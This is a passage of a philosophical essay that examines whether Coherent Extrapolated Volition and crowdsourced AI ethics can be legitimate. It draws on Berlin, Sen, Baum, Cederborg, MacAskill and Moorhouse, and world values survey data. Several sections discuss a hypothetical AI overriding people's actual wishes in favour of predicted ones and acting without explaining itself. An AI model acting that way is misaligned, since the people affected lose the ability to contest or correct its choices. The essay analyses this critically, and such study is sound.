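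In a referendum, people debate a proposed policy they know, vote on it, and can see how the votes produced the result. Those who lose have a political reason to accept it. In crowdsourcing, people judge many separate cases, and the AI extracts a policy that nobody has seen. Participants cannot debate that policy beforehand because it does not yet exist, and they cannot tell afterwards how their answers affected it. Schuster and Kilov hold that supplying data in this way is not voting.

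Schuster and Kilov also think that neither consent nor convergence could make crowdsourcing legitimate. Both conditions require that everyone affected have a good reason to accept the method, and someone might reasonably insist on deliberative democracy instead. That standard could also make ordinary elections illegitimate, but they answer that everyone plausibly has good reason to accept the basic structure of a democratic society. They leave it to defenders of crowdsourcing to show the same for their method.

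They do not discuss CEV, but much of their argument applies to it. The AI would predict what people would conclude after long discussion, but the living people would not have discussed or voted on anything. A citizen told that her extrapolated self had accepted a policy could not question that self or check how it had been persuaded. If she trusted the AI's predictions, she might have reason to trust the result, but her reason would be like a patient's for trusting a surgeon rather than a voter's for accepting defeat.

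A defender could therefore propose an actual referendum on whether to run the procedure. People would debate CEV, vote on it and know at least in outline what they had authorised. This would give those who lost the vote a familiar reason to accept the decision. But voters would reasonably ask what the AI was likely to do, and a good answer would remove the ignorance that Yudkowsky partly relies on to keep the peace between opposing parties.

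### Decisions that come before any count

Before an AI can act on people's combined values, someone has to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Baum calls these choices standing, measurement and aggregation. He argues that they undermine the hope of leaving the ethics to society, because society has no single view until someone makes these choices.

Standing is disputed for children, who make up a large part of humanity, for murderers and other people with cruel preferences, and for animals and future generations. If only people now alive count, an AI may favour them heavily over a future population that could be far larger. If AIs count as well, anyone able to copy them can add votes, and enough copies could outvote humanity. Baum suggests that excluding AIs only because they would win would resemble the white minority's exclusion of the black majority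 under apartheid.

How values are measured can change the result even when everyone agrees whose values count. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ranged from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it does not matter at all. Some of the variation came from the kind of gain or loss involved, but much seemed to come from the method of measurement. Similarly, a self-driving car could be said to follow a woman's values whether it learned from how she drives or from how she thinks people ought to drive. If she cares about the environment but drives fast, the first method would produce a car that speeds and the second a car that saves energy.

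CEV would measure what people would want after reflection, and Baum doubts that this always improves on what they want now. He gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks Benatar's views before he considered the question were probably better. He also questions Yudkowsky's preference for what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", since groups can fall into conformity and favour their own members, while philosophers working mostly alone have produced much of the best moral thought. A defender can answer that one philosopher's conclusion would carry little weight among billions of people's. But this answer relies on the majority to outweigh faulty reflection, when the purpose of reflection was to improve on the majority's current views.

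Aggregation brings back the disputes about cycles and strength, and adds disputes about how to group people. Each American state has two senators whatever its population, a compromise made in 1787 to protect small states, so people in small states have more influence per person than people in large ones. An AI that gave everyone an equal vote would avoid that inequality but would also lose the protection. Letting some people have more influence than others can be worse, however. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so a few persistent users taught it to be obscene. Baum thinks that one vote per person might have produced better behaviour. Majority rule would have protected most people from a loud minority in this case.

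Baum concludes that counting people's views can limit how far designers impose their own, but cannot prevent it. He therefore thinks a designer might as well consider choosing an ethical theory directly, since that would raise many of the same questions. This seems hasty, because a designer who decides that all living adults should count imposes less on them than one who decides what they should all value. For example, people who reject each other's religions can agree to be counted equally more easily than they can agree on a religion.

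Yudkowsky would let the first procedure revise even the rule about who counts, and he imagined that the extrapolated majority might later extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Baum replies that the original electorate still controls any such change. In the United States and other countries, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them, so women could not vote on their own exclusion.

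## The objection that convergence among communities ignores individual autonomy

The autonomy objection holds that adding up everyone's wishes may be the wrong way to decide how one person lives. Counting those wishes fairly therefore does not answer the objection, although it would have answered the complaint of women who could not vote.

People who raise this objection may have any of three complaints in mind. First, a community may agree on a view that many of its members reject, so the result leaves out the dissenters' views. Second, an AI that predicts what a woman would want after long reflection may overrule what she actually wants. Third, some choices, such as what she reads or whom she marries, may be hers to make even if everyone else would agree, after any amount of thought, that she should choose differently.

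### Dissenters inside a community

Suppose three valleys have a hundred adults each. In every valley, sixty people hold that a daughter needs her father's permission to marry, and the other forty, including most of the daughters, disagree. An AI that asks each valley for its considered view will find that all three agree, although 120 of the 300 adults reject the rule. If a dozen elders speak for each valley, the agreement may be among only 36 people.

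Agreement between the valleys also removes the dissenters' best remedy, which is to move. A daughter who isn't allowed to choose can move to a valley that lets her, but if all three valleys agree to forbid it, she has nowhere to go. Dissenters therefore have reason to hope that communities keep disagreeing.

This difficulty affects any proposal that treats cultures, nations or traditions as the parties to an agreement. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, for example, refers to a consensus that might emerge as humanity's moral traditions grew in ways those traditions endorse. A tradition can endorse a change only through the people who speak for it, and somebody has to decide whether those people include, for example, daughters as well as their parents.

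Describing the community's will more accurately would not solve the problem. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg contrasts extrapolating one person with extrapolating a group. A person already has wishes before anyone extrapolates them, so she can object to a bad extrapolation. A group has no wishes until someone picks a rule for settling its members' disagreements, including their disagreements about how to settle disagreements. Different rules give the same hundred people different wills, and the group has no earlier will that dissenters could appeal to.

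Cederborg compares a group and its members to a man named Gregg and his cells. Gregg might want his mind to be run on a computer and his body to be destroyed afterwards. An AI that did this would kill all his cells, but nobody would conclude that it had misread Gregg. What is good for a group may likewise be bad for the people in it. The comparison goes too far, because cells want nothing, whereas a group's will comes from people who nearly all want to avoid pain and early death. But it does correct the assumption that a community's real will would be good for every member.

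CEV extrapolates individuals, so it would count the forty dissenters in each valley. But it would extrapolate them as people who "had grown up farther together", with the daughters growing up alongside the fathers. Yudkowsky lets the AI leave out unwanted social influences, but people in the valleys disagree about whether the fathers' influence over the daughters is unwanted.

### The truer self

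The best-known warning against overruling people in the name of what they really want comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Berlin distinguished negative freedom, roughly which doors lie open to a person, from positive freedom, being master of one's own life. He warned that rulers had used the idea of positive freedom to control and repress people, though he did not reject it and later called it a valid universal goal.

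The idea gradually becomes a justification for repression. A man who drinks too much may say that his cravings control him, which divides him into a rational self that ought to rule and an impulsive self that ought to obey. Other people may then claim to know better than he does what his rational self wants. They may also identify that self with something larger, such as a church, a class or a state, whose will he supposedly shares whether he knows it or not. They can then force him to act against his protests and tell him that he is only obeying himself.

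Berlin accepted that it may sometimes be right to coerce people for their own good. He objected to the further claim that this isn't coercion because they would choose the same thing if they were wiser, since what people would choose if they were different is not what they actually choose.

CEV goes through similar stages. It ranks an extrapolated self above the present one and merges that self with everyone else's. Yudkowsky shares some of Berlin's worry. As noted earlier, he thinks that between friends, Fred's answer stands if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He adds that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. But he exempts machines because they might lack the human faults behind the rule, namely bad prediction and a taste for meddling. Someone who thinks Fred's answer should stand because it is Fred's life has a reason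 that better prediction does not weaken.

Deferring to Fred in everything could also harm him. Yudkowsky imagines giving him a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous but grants it when Fred angrily orders it to stop arguing. If Fred dies, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing him this way and shooting him. This is a good reason for an AI to refuse some requests, but a weaker reason for it to rearrange Fred's life, because rearranging his life, unlike refusing him a lethal gift, would leave him less free than he was before.

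Fred also might never hear the argument. When a correspondent asked what happens if someone disagrees with the result of CEV, Yudkowsky answered that complete silence might be a suitable response. He thought a CEV that argued with people, or even showed its reasoning, would harm them, because they should invent their own philosophies instead of consulting an oracle. Silence spares Fred lectures about his true self, but it also means the AI may act against his wishes without giving him the explanation a friend would owe him.

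Yudkowsky avoids the pretence Berlin attacked, since he does not claim that an outvoted person has secretly consented, and he openly expects that people will sometimes affect one another without consent. He comes closer to that pretence when the AI weighs a person's present decision against what her future self would think. He says her present decision counts for something but may be overridden if her later self would predictably be horrified.

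Berlin began his lecture by saying that where people agree about ends, the only questions left are about means, which are technical rather than political. An AI that acted on predicted agreement would treat a question about ends as technical while the people concerned were still arguing about it.

### Two readers and one book

The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that even a wish everybody shares can conflict with a person's authority over her own affairs. His example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. The book can go to either man or to nobody.

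| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy Prude's embarrassment more. Suppose each man has the final say over whether he reads the book or nobody does.

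1. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides, and he wants to read it. So Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it.
2. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude decides, and he would rather not. So nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it.
3. Both men prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd. So Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it.

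These three judgements form a cycle. If Prude gets the book, he reads it against his will. If Lewd gets it, both men would prefer that Prude had it. If nobody gets it, Lewd goes without a book that only he has the right to refuse. Sen's theorem generalises the example. No rule can find a best option for every possible set of preferences while also respecting every unanimous preference and giving at least two people the final say over at least one private choice each.

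This conflict is a more serious problem for the convergence criterion than a clash with a majority would be, because two people who prefer the same outcome are unanimous. If the only alternative were to give the book to Lewd, an AI that carried out every shared wish would make Prude read it.

The two men could strike a bargain. Prude would promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and each would have used his authority over his own reading instead of losing it. But someone would have to make sure that Prude actually read the book. Each man might also decline to bargain, since a person can want his neighbour to read something that would do him good without thinking he is entitled to arrange it.

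A defender of CEV can also hope that reflection would stop both men from caring what the other reads. The circle would then disappear, because Sen's proof requires some people to have preferences about other people's private choices. But better information need not remove such preferences. Prude may learn everything about Lewd and the novel and still think that the novel is bad for Lewd.

### Preferences about other people

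The simplest remedy is to limit how much anyone's wishes about Lewd can count. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) develops such a remedy in response to a version of CEV that works like a parliament. Bostrom had suggested a parliament of moral theories for a person unsure which theory is true. In Yudkowsky's adaptation, each delegate represents a human being, and the delegates bargain over what kind of AI should come next. They must bargain as if one randomly drawn vote would settle the matter. This imaginary lottery gives a majority some reason to make concessions to a minority.

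Bargaining among delegates also gives more leverage to groups that want to do more harm. Cederborg imagines a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. The other delegates must treat this as a real risk, so they have to offer a lesser punishment that the fanatics would accept and vote for instead. The lesser punishment could still be hideous, because it only has to be much milder than the worst one a superintelligence could devise.

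Arbital includes a note that Yudkowsky added in 2023, with figures that show how small the group could be. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Score heaven as 1, hell as −100 and nothing at all as 0. If the other 99% refuse to deal with the 1%, the imaginary lottery gives them an expected score of

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

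They would be slightly better off giving up the whole future in return for being left unharmed. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to base the bargaining on a random dictator. But without the random choice of a dictator, a 51% majority could again do as it liked.

Cederborg argues that the fault arises because a person has almost no influence over which wishes about her the AI adopts. She is one among billions in that decision, as in every other. In a modified version of the parliament, the AI ignores a preference about anyone the parliament represents unless it counts as concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI's taking it into account. The AI then ignores the fanatics' wish to torment heretics, so nobody has to make concessions to the fanatics to prevent it.

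In Sen's example, Lewd wants Prude to read the book because it would embarrass him. The rule excludes this preference because it does not express concern for Prude's well-being and Prude would not approve of it. Without it, the two men no longer share a wish that Prude read the book, and the circle breaks. But Prude wants to keep the book from Lewd because he thinks it would harm Lewd. That wish counts as concern, so the AI must still weigh it. If a billion people shared Prude's opinion, their concern might lead the AI to keep the book from Lewd.

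The fanatics could use the same loophole. An inquisitor who believes that pain will save a heretic's soul is concerned for the heretic's well-being, however mistaken he is about it. Cederborg says that the rule works on essentially any common-sense reading, and most people would not call torture a form of concern. But the AI would have to apply some account of what is good for Steve, and if that account is not Steve's own, Berlin's warning applies to it. Requiring Steve's approval in every case would close the loophole, but it would also stop a mother's wishes for her baby from counting, since a baby cannot approve of anything. The rule also doesn't protect minds that the AI might create later, because they are not among the people whose wishes the AI represents.

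Cederborg presents influence over preferences about oneself as necessary but not sufficient, and argues that no AI which does what a group wants can provide it. His proof in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* uses a man called Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants Dave to stop being that sort of person. They agree about everything else, they all feel equally strongly, and nobody cares about autonomy as such. The AI can change Dave without side effects. No AI can both do what the group wants, which is to change Dave, and give him influence over preferences about himself, which would mean leaving him alone.

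The proof is sound for the case Cederborg sets up, but it depends heavily on the stipulation that nobody cares about autonomy, and in a real population some people do. The illustrative formula used earlier multiplies the share of people who have a wish by the strength of that wish. If practically everyone wants Dave to change with a strength of 0.01, their wish scores 0.01. If 5% of people hold with a strength of 0.5 that nobody should alter a man's character against his will, their wish scores 0.025 and Dave stays as he is. This result is almost entirely due to them, since Dave's own wish, at full strength, adds only about one eight-billionth to the score.

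### Why Yudkowsky starts with everyone

In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky asked himself why the AI should extrapolate humanity as a whole when it could give each individual their own wish. Under that alternative, people who wanted the extrapolated majority to influence them could choose that for themselves.

He accepts that individual volition might be a good place for the process to end, but argues that it cannot start there. An individual procedure needs rules about who counts as an individual, where one person's domain stops, and what happens when two people's wishes conflict. If the AI extrapolates and serves each person's volition separately, those volitions cannot rewrite the rules, so the programmers' mistakes would be permanent. A collective procedure can replace itself with an individual one, but not the reverse. He calls this "a one-way hatch", and says he would recommend starting with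 individuals if it opened only in the other direction.

Programmers who started with individual volition would have to define an individual correctly at the first attempt, deciding whether a chimpanzee is one and whether two copies of the same uploaded mind are one or two. Infants, who do not yet want to become adults, are a harder case. An individual procedure would ignore everything outside the infant, including its parents' wishes, unless something in the infant's own volition pointed to them. Yudkowsky imagines that someone checking the result might have to judge between grieving parents and learned philosophical justifications. He suggests that humanity might one day require every mind to reach some adequate state before it chooses its own direction, much as a six-year-old has to become eighteen. An individual procedure could not adopt that rule, because other people would have made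 it for the child.

Christian Rovner, whose worry about coercion Yudkowsky printed, replied that when a minority believed in a right, he wanted its members to have power over themselves, not over other people. Yudkowsky answered that building this into the AI would still be choosing libertarianism for humankind, many of whom are not libertarians. He urged Rovner to go one step further and say, "I won't impose my libertarianism on humankind."

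Yudkowsky had once been a libertarian who wanted to rule out even the slightest influence without consent, but he later came to think that this would abolish much of human nature, including some parts worth keeping. He conceded to Rovner that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, even with the one-way hatch. He was unsure whether it was correct, and he called the collective start a matter of moral caution.

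Yudkowsky thought that if people chose to live under CEV, it should set a few universal background rules and leave the details of individual lives alone. He did not expect a good outcome to feel like government by committee. The rules would work like laws of nature, such as the present rule that people age, weaken and die, which he would like to replace. They should be clear and few enough to learn in a reasonable time, so that the world would be easier to understand than any modern legal system. Guaranteeing this arrangement would meet much of the autonomy objection, but Yudkowsky deliberately left it out of the starting procedure. It is his guess about what people would choose, and the AI need not follow it if they choose something else.

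### Whether the hatch opens only one way

People who started under an individual procedure could still form collectives. A hundred million of them could agree to live by whatever most of them would want, as people now join churches and partnerships, but they could not bind anyone who refused. Changing the rules for everyone would take everyone's agreement, and if only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 holdouts among eight billion people. Yudkowsky is therefore right that bad universal rules would probably stay in place. But someone who values autonomy will not regard the power to refuse as a defect. The loss from keeping bad rules is clearest for infants and others who can neither join a collective nor refuse to.

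Designers could also choose something in between, such as individual rules that 95% of people could amend. Many countries protect basic rights in a similar way, by making the constitution harder to change than ordinary law. The programmers would still have to choose the 95%, as Yudkowsky would object, but they also have to choose a starting rule under his proposal. Cederborg's modified parliament can handle infants better than pure individual volition can, because it counts parents' concern for a child. Unfortunately, the same provision also counts Prude's preferences about other people.

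A collective start might not lead to individual freedom, because the majority could first change the people who would have wanted that freedom. Yudkowsky himself imagines that 80% of humanity might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. They could vote to exclude the other 20% from the procedure, or ensure that the 20% grew up selfish too. Hardly anyone would then be left who wanted to undo it. Similarly, once the AI has changed Dave, he will never ask for his old self back.

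An obvious safeguard would be to forbid changes of that kind from the start. Yudkowsky refuses to write rights into the starting procedure because he expects that if he wrote down ten, at least three would be wrong. If each right had an independent 70% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten were correct would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, which is a good reason not to write a long list. But a single right would still have a 70% chance. His estimate is therefore a much weaker argument against one narrow, temporary rule, such as a ban on the AI altering a competent adult's mind without her actual consent until humanity has settled on what comes next.

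Such a rule would fit Yudkowsky's view that programmers may have an off switch but not a steering wheel, since it would steer nobody. A murderer could still be arrested, because the AI could restrain him without changing his character. The rule might prolong some misery if people refused a change that they would later have been glad of. But they could still accept the change later, whereas Dave could not get his old self back.

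The safeguard would have to be narrow. Cederborg points out that, in a large enough group, anything a powerful AI does will leave somebody worse off, and so will doing nothing. If each person could veto whatever affected her, no option would be left. She can have the final say only over matters that are especially her own, and people will disagree about which those are, as when Prude thinks that what Lewd reads concerns everyone.

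### Protection that depends on other people

CEV looks tolerant in Arbital's example of pizza toppings because people disagree about toppings, and the AI leaves open any matter on which their wishes fail to cohere. If nearly everyone came to find pineapple on pizza disgusting, the AI would no longer have that reason to leave alone the few who liked it. A dissenter would therefore lose this protection when everyone else agrees, which is when she needs it most.

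A defender can answer that people would agree on the principle that each person should choose their own pizza toppings, whatever they thought of pineapple. Yudkowsky guesses that whatever replaces the starting procedure will include a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds every later system even if humanity changes its mind. He also predicts that the majority will later say those rights should never have been put to a vote. Such rights would protect autonomy much more firmly than a freedom that exists only because people disagree. But they protect nobody until the vote establishes them, and the people who need them most have the least influence on that vote.

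Arbital describes a further check for the case in which 90% of humanity is irredeemably selfish. The AI would extrapolate the project's contributors and let them accept or reject everyone's CEV as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. This might save future minds from slavery, but it would not help Dave, because the contributors also want him to stop cracking his knuckles, and he has no vote unless he contributed himself.

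Rights have always depended on other people to some extent. A free press needs judges who will defend it and voters who will tolerate it. But a woman whose neighbours turn against her can usually keep her opinions to herself, find allies or leave, and she may outlast them. If an AI that nobody could escape or resist acted on a predicted consensus, she could do little but hope that the consensus included a principle of leaving people alone. Many religious believers now think they have a duty to correct how others live, and extrapolating the believers' values would protect those others only if the extrapolated values no longer included that duty.

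## Whether moral views converge

An AI acting on extrapolated wishes would leave dissenters alone only if enough other people, on reflection, no longer wanted to correct them. Defenders of the convergence criterion expect reflection to produce many such changes. Critics expect people's considered views to remain different, or to diverge further the longer they think. Nobody has reflected for as long or as well as the criterion supposes, so the evidence is indirect and consists of arguments about how reflection works and studies of people who have done a little of it.

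### Why reflection might bring people together

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives three reasons why people's unselfish preferences might come to match. First, many moral disagreements may be about facts. A socialist and a conservative each want to educate the public by handing out political literature, but they cannot work together because each thinks the other's literature is wrong. If they disagree mainly about which policies work, better social science would bring them closer. Second, there may be moral facts that people can investigate, in which case they may one day agree about ethics as they agree about physics. Third, even if there are no moral facts, human beings may be alike enough to reach the same conclusions by reflection. Assadi has doubts about this last reason, since there may be many ways to reflect, and people who start with different values may end with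 different ones even if they reflect in the same way.

Societies may also converge on some moral rules because they need cooperation. Suppose the members of one society ultimately care only about making paperclips, and those of another only about making staples. Theft would hinder both societies, so both would probably come to forbid it. They could agree about much of everyday morality and still fight over the steel they both need. Human morality may likewise combine rules that any lasting society would work out with aims that only some people, or only some species, happen to have. Convergence on the rules would then be little evidence about the aims.

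A more hopeful argument for convergence starts from how people already treat moral reflection. They often change their minds for reasons that would have persuaded their earlier selves. They also give some weight to the opinions of intelligent people who have thought about a question for longer, and more so in ethics than in matters of taste. If you had to hand control of the future to a stranger, you might care less about her present opinions than about whether she would work hard to find out what was right. These attitudes make sense if careful thinkers tend to reach similar conclusions. Evolution also shows convergence, as when vertebrates and octopuses separately developed camera-like eyes.

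Separate lineages evolved similar eyes because light behaves the same way everywhere, but it is unclear what would make moral views converge in a similar way. The trust people place in other careful thinkers is also weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. Most of those thinkers come from the same culture, or from older cultures that shaped it, so they may agree because they influenced one another. Agreement with a society that had never had contact with ours would be much better evidence.

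### A demanding kind of convergence

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take the more pessimistic side in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They ask whether humanity will reach a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the value it could have. They assume that very few possible futures qualify, and compare humanity to the crew of a ship looking for a small, distant island. The crew might reach it if nearly all of them worked out where it was and wanted to go there.

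MacAskill and Moorhouse call this WAM-convergence, short for widespread, accurate and motivational. Convergence is widespread if it includes most people who have power, accurate if those people come to understand correctly what makes the future good, and motivational if that understanding gives them a significant desire to bring such a future about. They must want the good *de dicto*, which here means wanting whatever turns out to be best. Suppose Alice fights racism and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on in the same way after learning that something else was better, she does not want the good *de dicto*.

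The definition also assumes "reasonably good conditions", meaning that no early decision or disaster has ruled out the best futures. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that under such conditions even a world dictator would have a good chance of discovering what was valuable and pursuing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people are unlikely to do this even when power is widely shared.

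CEV requires something weaker than WAM-convergence. It leaves people free wherever their wishes fail to cohere, so it can be useful even if they agree about only a few things. Yudkowsky also claims no moral authority for its output, so the agreement need not be accurate. But CEV requires people's motivations to converge, because it extrapolates what they would want. If everyone came to believe that they ought to give most of their wealth to strangers, but nobody came to want to, their moral beliefs would have converged and CEV would have no shared wish to act on.

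### What present agreement is worth

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this doesn't show that humanity already shares most of its values, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well, and someone who thinks that what matters is getting what one wants will both want good hospitals. With enough technology, they would want different things. The hedonist's ideal life might become uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the other would regard as missing almost everything of value.

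They also point out that people have reasons to conform. People with unusual moral opinions can lose friends and trade, and a small group can lose its safety. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their disapproval may be entirely sincere, but a survey taken today would show only that they agree with their neighbours, not that federal pressure was part of the reason.

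Competition can make ways of life converge without persuading anyone. Assadi describes how farming replaced hunting and gathering almost everywhere, although early farmers were worse fed and had more disease. Farming supported larger populations, and larger populations tended to win fights over land. The worldwide spread of farming therefore does not show that people preferred it on reflection. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* similarly concludes that a historical tendency towards agreement does not support moral realism until somebody has shown, from the history itself, why people came to agree.

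The other reason for doubting present agreement is that people have reflected so little. Their views may diverge with more reflection, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in directions ten degrees apart will be only about 1.7 metres apart after each has walked 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

This comparison to walkers assumes flat ground. If the land sloped down to a single valley, people who set out in different directions would meet at the bottom, and if there were several valleys, they would gather in several places. The comparison therefore shows only that people who agree now could diverge later, not that they will. MacAskill and Moorhouse still need a reason to think that moral reflection would not lead everyone to the same views, and they give one only for the case where there are no moral truths.

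Two moral views may also agree for a long time before they diverge. Both might support curing easily cured diseases first and then ending extreme poverty. Their priorities could match for centuries, until the next improvement under one view ruled out what mattered most under the other. This later disagreement defeats a plan that needs agreement about the best possible future. It matters less for an AI that could make the improvements both views support and leave the disputed choice for later, as long as nothing it did along the way favoured one view.

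### What advanced AI would add

Bostrom has suggested that even the most celebrated philosophers are barely able to do philosophy at all. If so, superintelligent advisers might settle questions that nobody has yet been able to settle. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make far more reflection possible. A person could run billions of simulations of herself reflecting for millions of years, from different starting points and by different methods. AI could also correct her factual mistakes and any faults in her reasoning that she would recognise once someone pointed them out.

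They do not expect this to lead most people to the same moral views, partly because many people will not ask an open question. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. A believer could likewise ask an AI to reflect only within the limits of his religion. Others would refuse to accept the results. For example, you might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger, but you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

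Explanation may not help, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade her after an hour. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare explaining such an argument to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

CEV seems to avoid this difficulty, because the AI would act on the extrapolated wish whether or not the living person could follow the reasoning. But Yudkowsky's definition also requires the AI to extrapolate people in the way they want. If the believer wants his faith held fixed, an AI that obeys him will produce a better-informed version of his present views, which will not converge with the views of anyone outside the religion. An AI that ignores this wish may find more agreement, but only by using a method of reflection that he rejects.

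Wealth might also lead people to do more for others. People usually satisfy their own needs first, so a society millions of times richer than ours might have a great deal left over. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this idea on billionaires, who together own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, they would earn $800 billion a year. Their philanthropy comes to about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence, since billionaires are not a random sample of humanity, but it suggests that selfish wants can grow with the means to satisfy them. Some people might want to collect galaxies. People may also spend what is left over on a mistaken ideology.

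### With or without moral truth

The main argument in *Convergence and Compromise* comes in two halves, one for each answer to the question whether there are moral truths.

If there are moral facts, people who reflect well are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think the true morality would probably strike most of them as weird, even alien. Some philosophers hold that moral beliefs motivate by their nature. If they are right, people who do not want to make sacrifices have a reason to avoid learning what morality requires, much as people avoid lectures about giving to charity. Other philosophers hold that someone can believe something is a duty and have no motivation to do it. In that case, few people might act on the moral truth even if everyone accepted it.

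If there are instead no moral truths apart from what people would value on reflection, morality would require less of people that they did not already want, but different people would have less reason to end up with the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the questions that reflection leaves open "free parameters". Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Many possible experiences are ones nobody has ever had. The process of reflection also has free parameters. One person might trust her intuitions about cases while another prefers simple principles. People also differ in how far they will move from their original views and how much they mind being inconsistent.

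As a rough illustration, suppose a mostly-great future depends on twenty moral questions, and two reflective people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. On average they will agree on eighteen, but the chance that they agree on all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so they will probably disagree about which futures are mostly great. An AI that acts only where people agree could still act on the questions they agree on. Billions of people would agree on fewer questions, but there may be some to which almost any way of reflecting gives the same answer.

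A defender of convergence can appeal to what humans have in common. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that shared human preferences are far too weak to lead two people to the same view out of an astronomical number of possibilities. Their answer is persuasive when the question is which kind of experience is best, but much less so when the question is whether to torture everyone, because people with almost any of those views would reject that. How much convergence to expect therefore depends on how exact the agreement has to be.

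MacAskill and Moorhouse end by comparing three possibilities. The first is that hardly any minds with different preferences would converge, even in good conditions. The second is that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. The third is that a fair share of humans, aliens and AIs would all converge. Many people hold the second view, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think their argument makes it less plausible. Anything strong enough to draw all humans to exactly the same values probably lies in the world or in the arguments, so it should draw other minds too. Someone who expects convergence can agree with this, because anyone who holds the second view has to explain why humans are similar enough to converge and nothing else is.

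The convergence criterion faces a difficulty whether or not moral views converge. If any thoughtful mind would reach the same values, designers don't need to extrapolate from humanity in particular to find them. If hardly any minds would, extrapolating from humanity won't find them either. The second case is less of a problem if rough agreement is enough, since nearly all humans may want to avoid a universe full of paperclips, even though an AI built to make paperclips would not. In either case, designers could still extrapolate from everyone's values for the sake of fairness.

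MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend acting mostly as if the third possibility were true, because they think one person's best efforts would achieve more in that case. This is advice about where to put one's effort, not a further reason to believe that minds converge.

### National values since 1981

If contact, wealth and education brought moral views together, countries' values should have grown more alike over the last forty years. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values*, using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022, to 40 questions that appeared in every wave. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how widely the averages were spread. A growing spread means that countries are diverging.

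The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions, and it grew most on those about personal freedom and obedience. Between the first wave and the last, it rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Jackson and Medvedev single out pairs of countries that show how such gaps develop.

| Question | Earlier survey | Later survey | Gap |
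|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is an important quality in a child | Australia 39%, Pakistan 32% | Australia 18%, Pakistan 49% | from 7 to 31 points |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia 0.45, Pakistan 0.10 | Australia 0.74, Pakistan 0.15 | from 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada 0.49, Hong Kong 0.29 | Canada 0.74, Hong Kong 0.44 | from 0.20 to 0.30 |

Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience. Canada and Hong Kong moved in the same direction on homosexuality but ended up further apart because Canada moved faster. A gap caused by different speeds could be temporary. If every country moved from 0.2 to 0.8 but some started later than others, the spread would grow at first and then shrink to zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse's remark that moral views seem to be converging on liberal democratic values is about the direction of change, which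 countries can share even while the distance between them grows.

The later survey waves fit this story but do not confirm it. Among 33 countries with data from all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not differ significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s, so the divergence has slowed. However, on the seven questions where views diverged most, average views in Asia and Africa stayed about the same, so most of the supposed latecomers had not visibly begun to change.

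Views on homosexuality in Canada and Hong Kong drew apart between 2000 and 2020, although income per head roughly doubled in both, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Many theorists had expected rising wealth to make values more alike. Neighbouring countries did become more alike, with the standardised association between living close together and having similar values rising from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. This looks more like convergence on several sets of values than on one, but neighbours may also simply copy each other.

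Jackson and Medvedev warn that different questions might give different results, and that the survey can miss groups such as indigenous peoples. The larger limit for the convergence criterion is that the survey records what people think now. Pakistanis and Australians do not have the same information, and few of them have spent years examining their views on divorce. The study is good evidence that trade, travel and television are not enough to make values converge, but it provides little evidence about what the same people would want if they all knew the same facts.

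### Disagreement among philosophers

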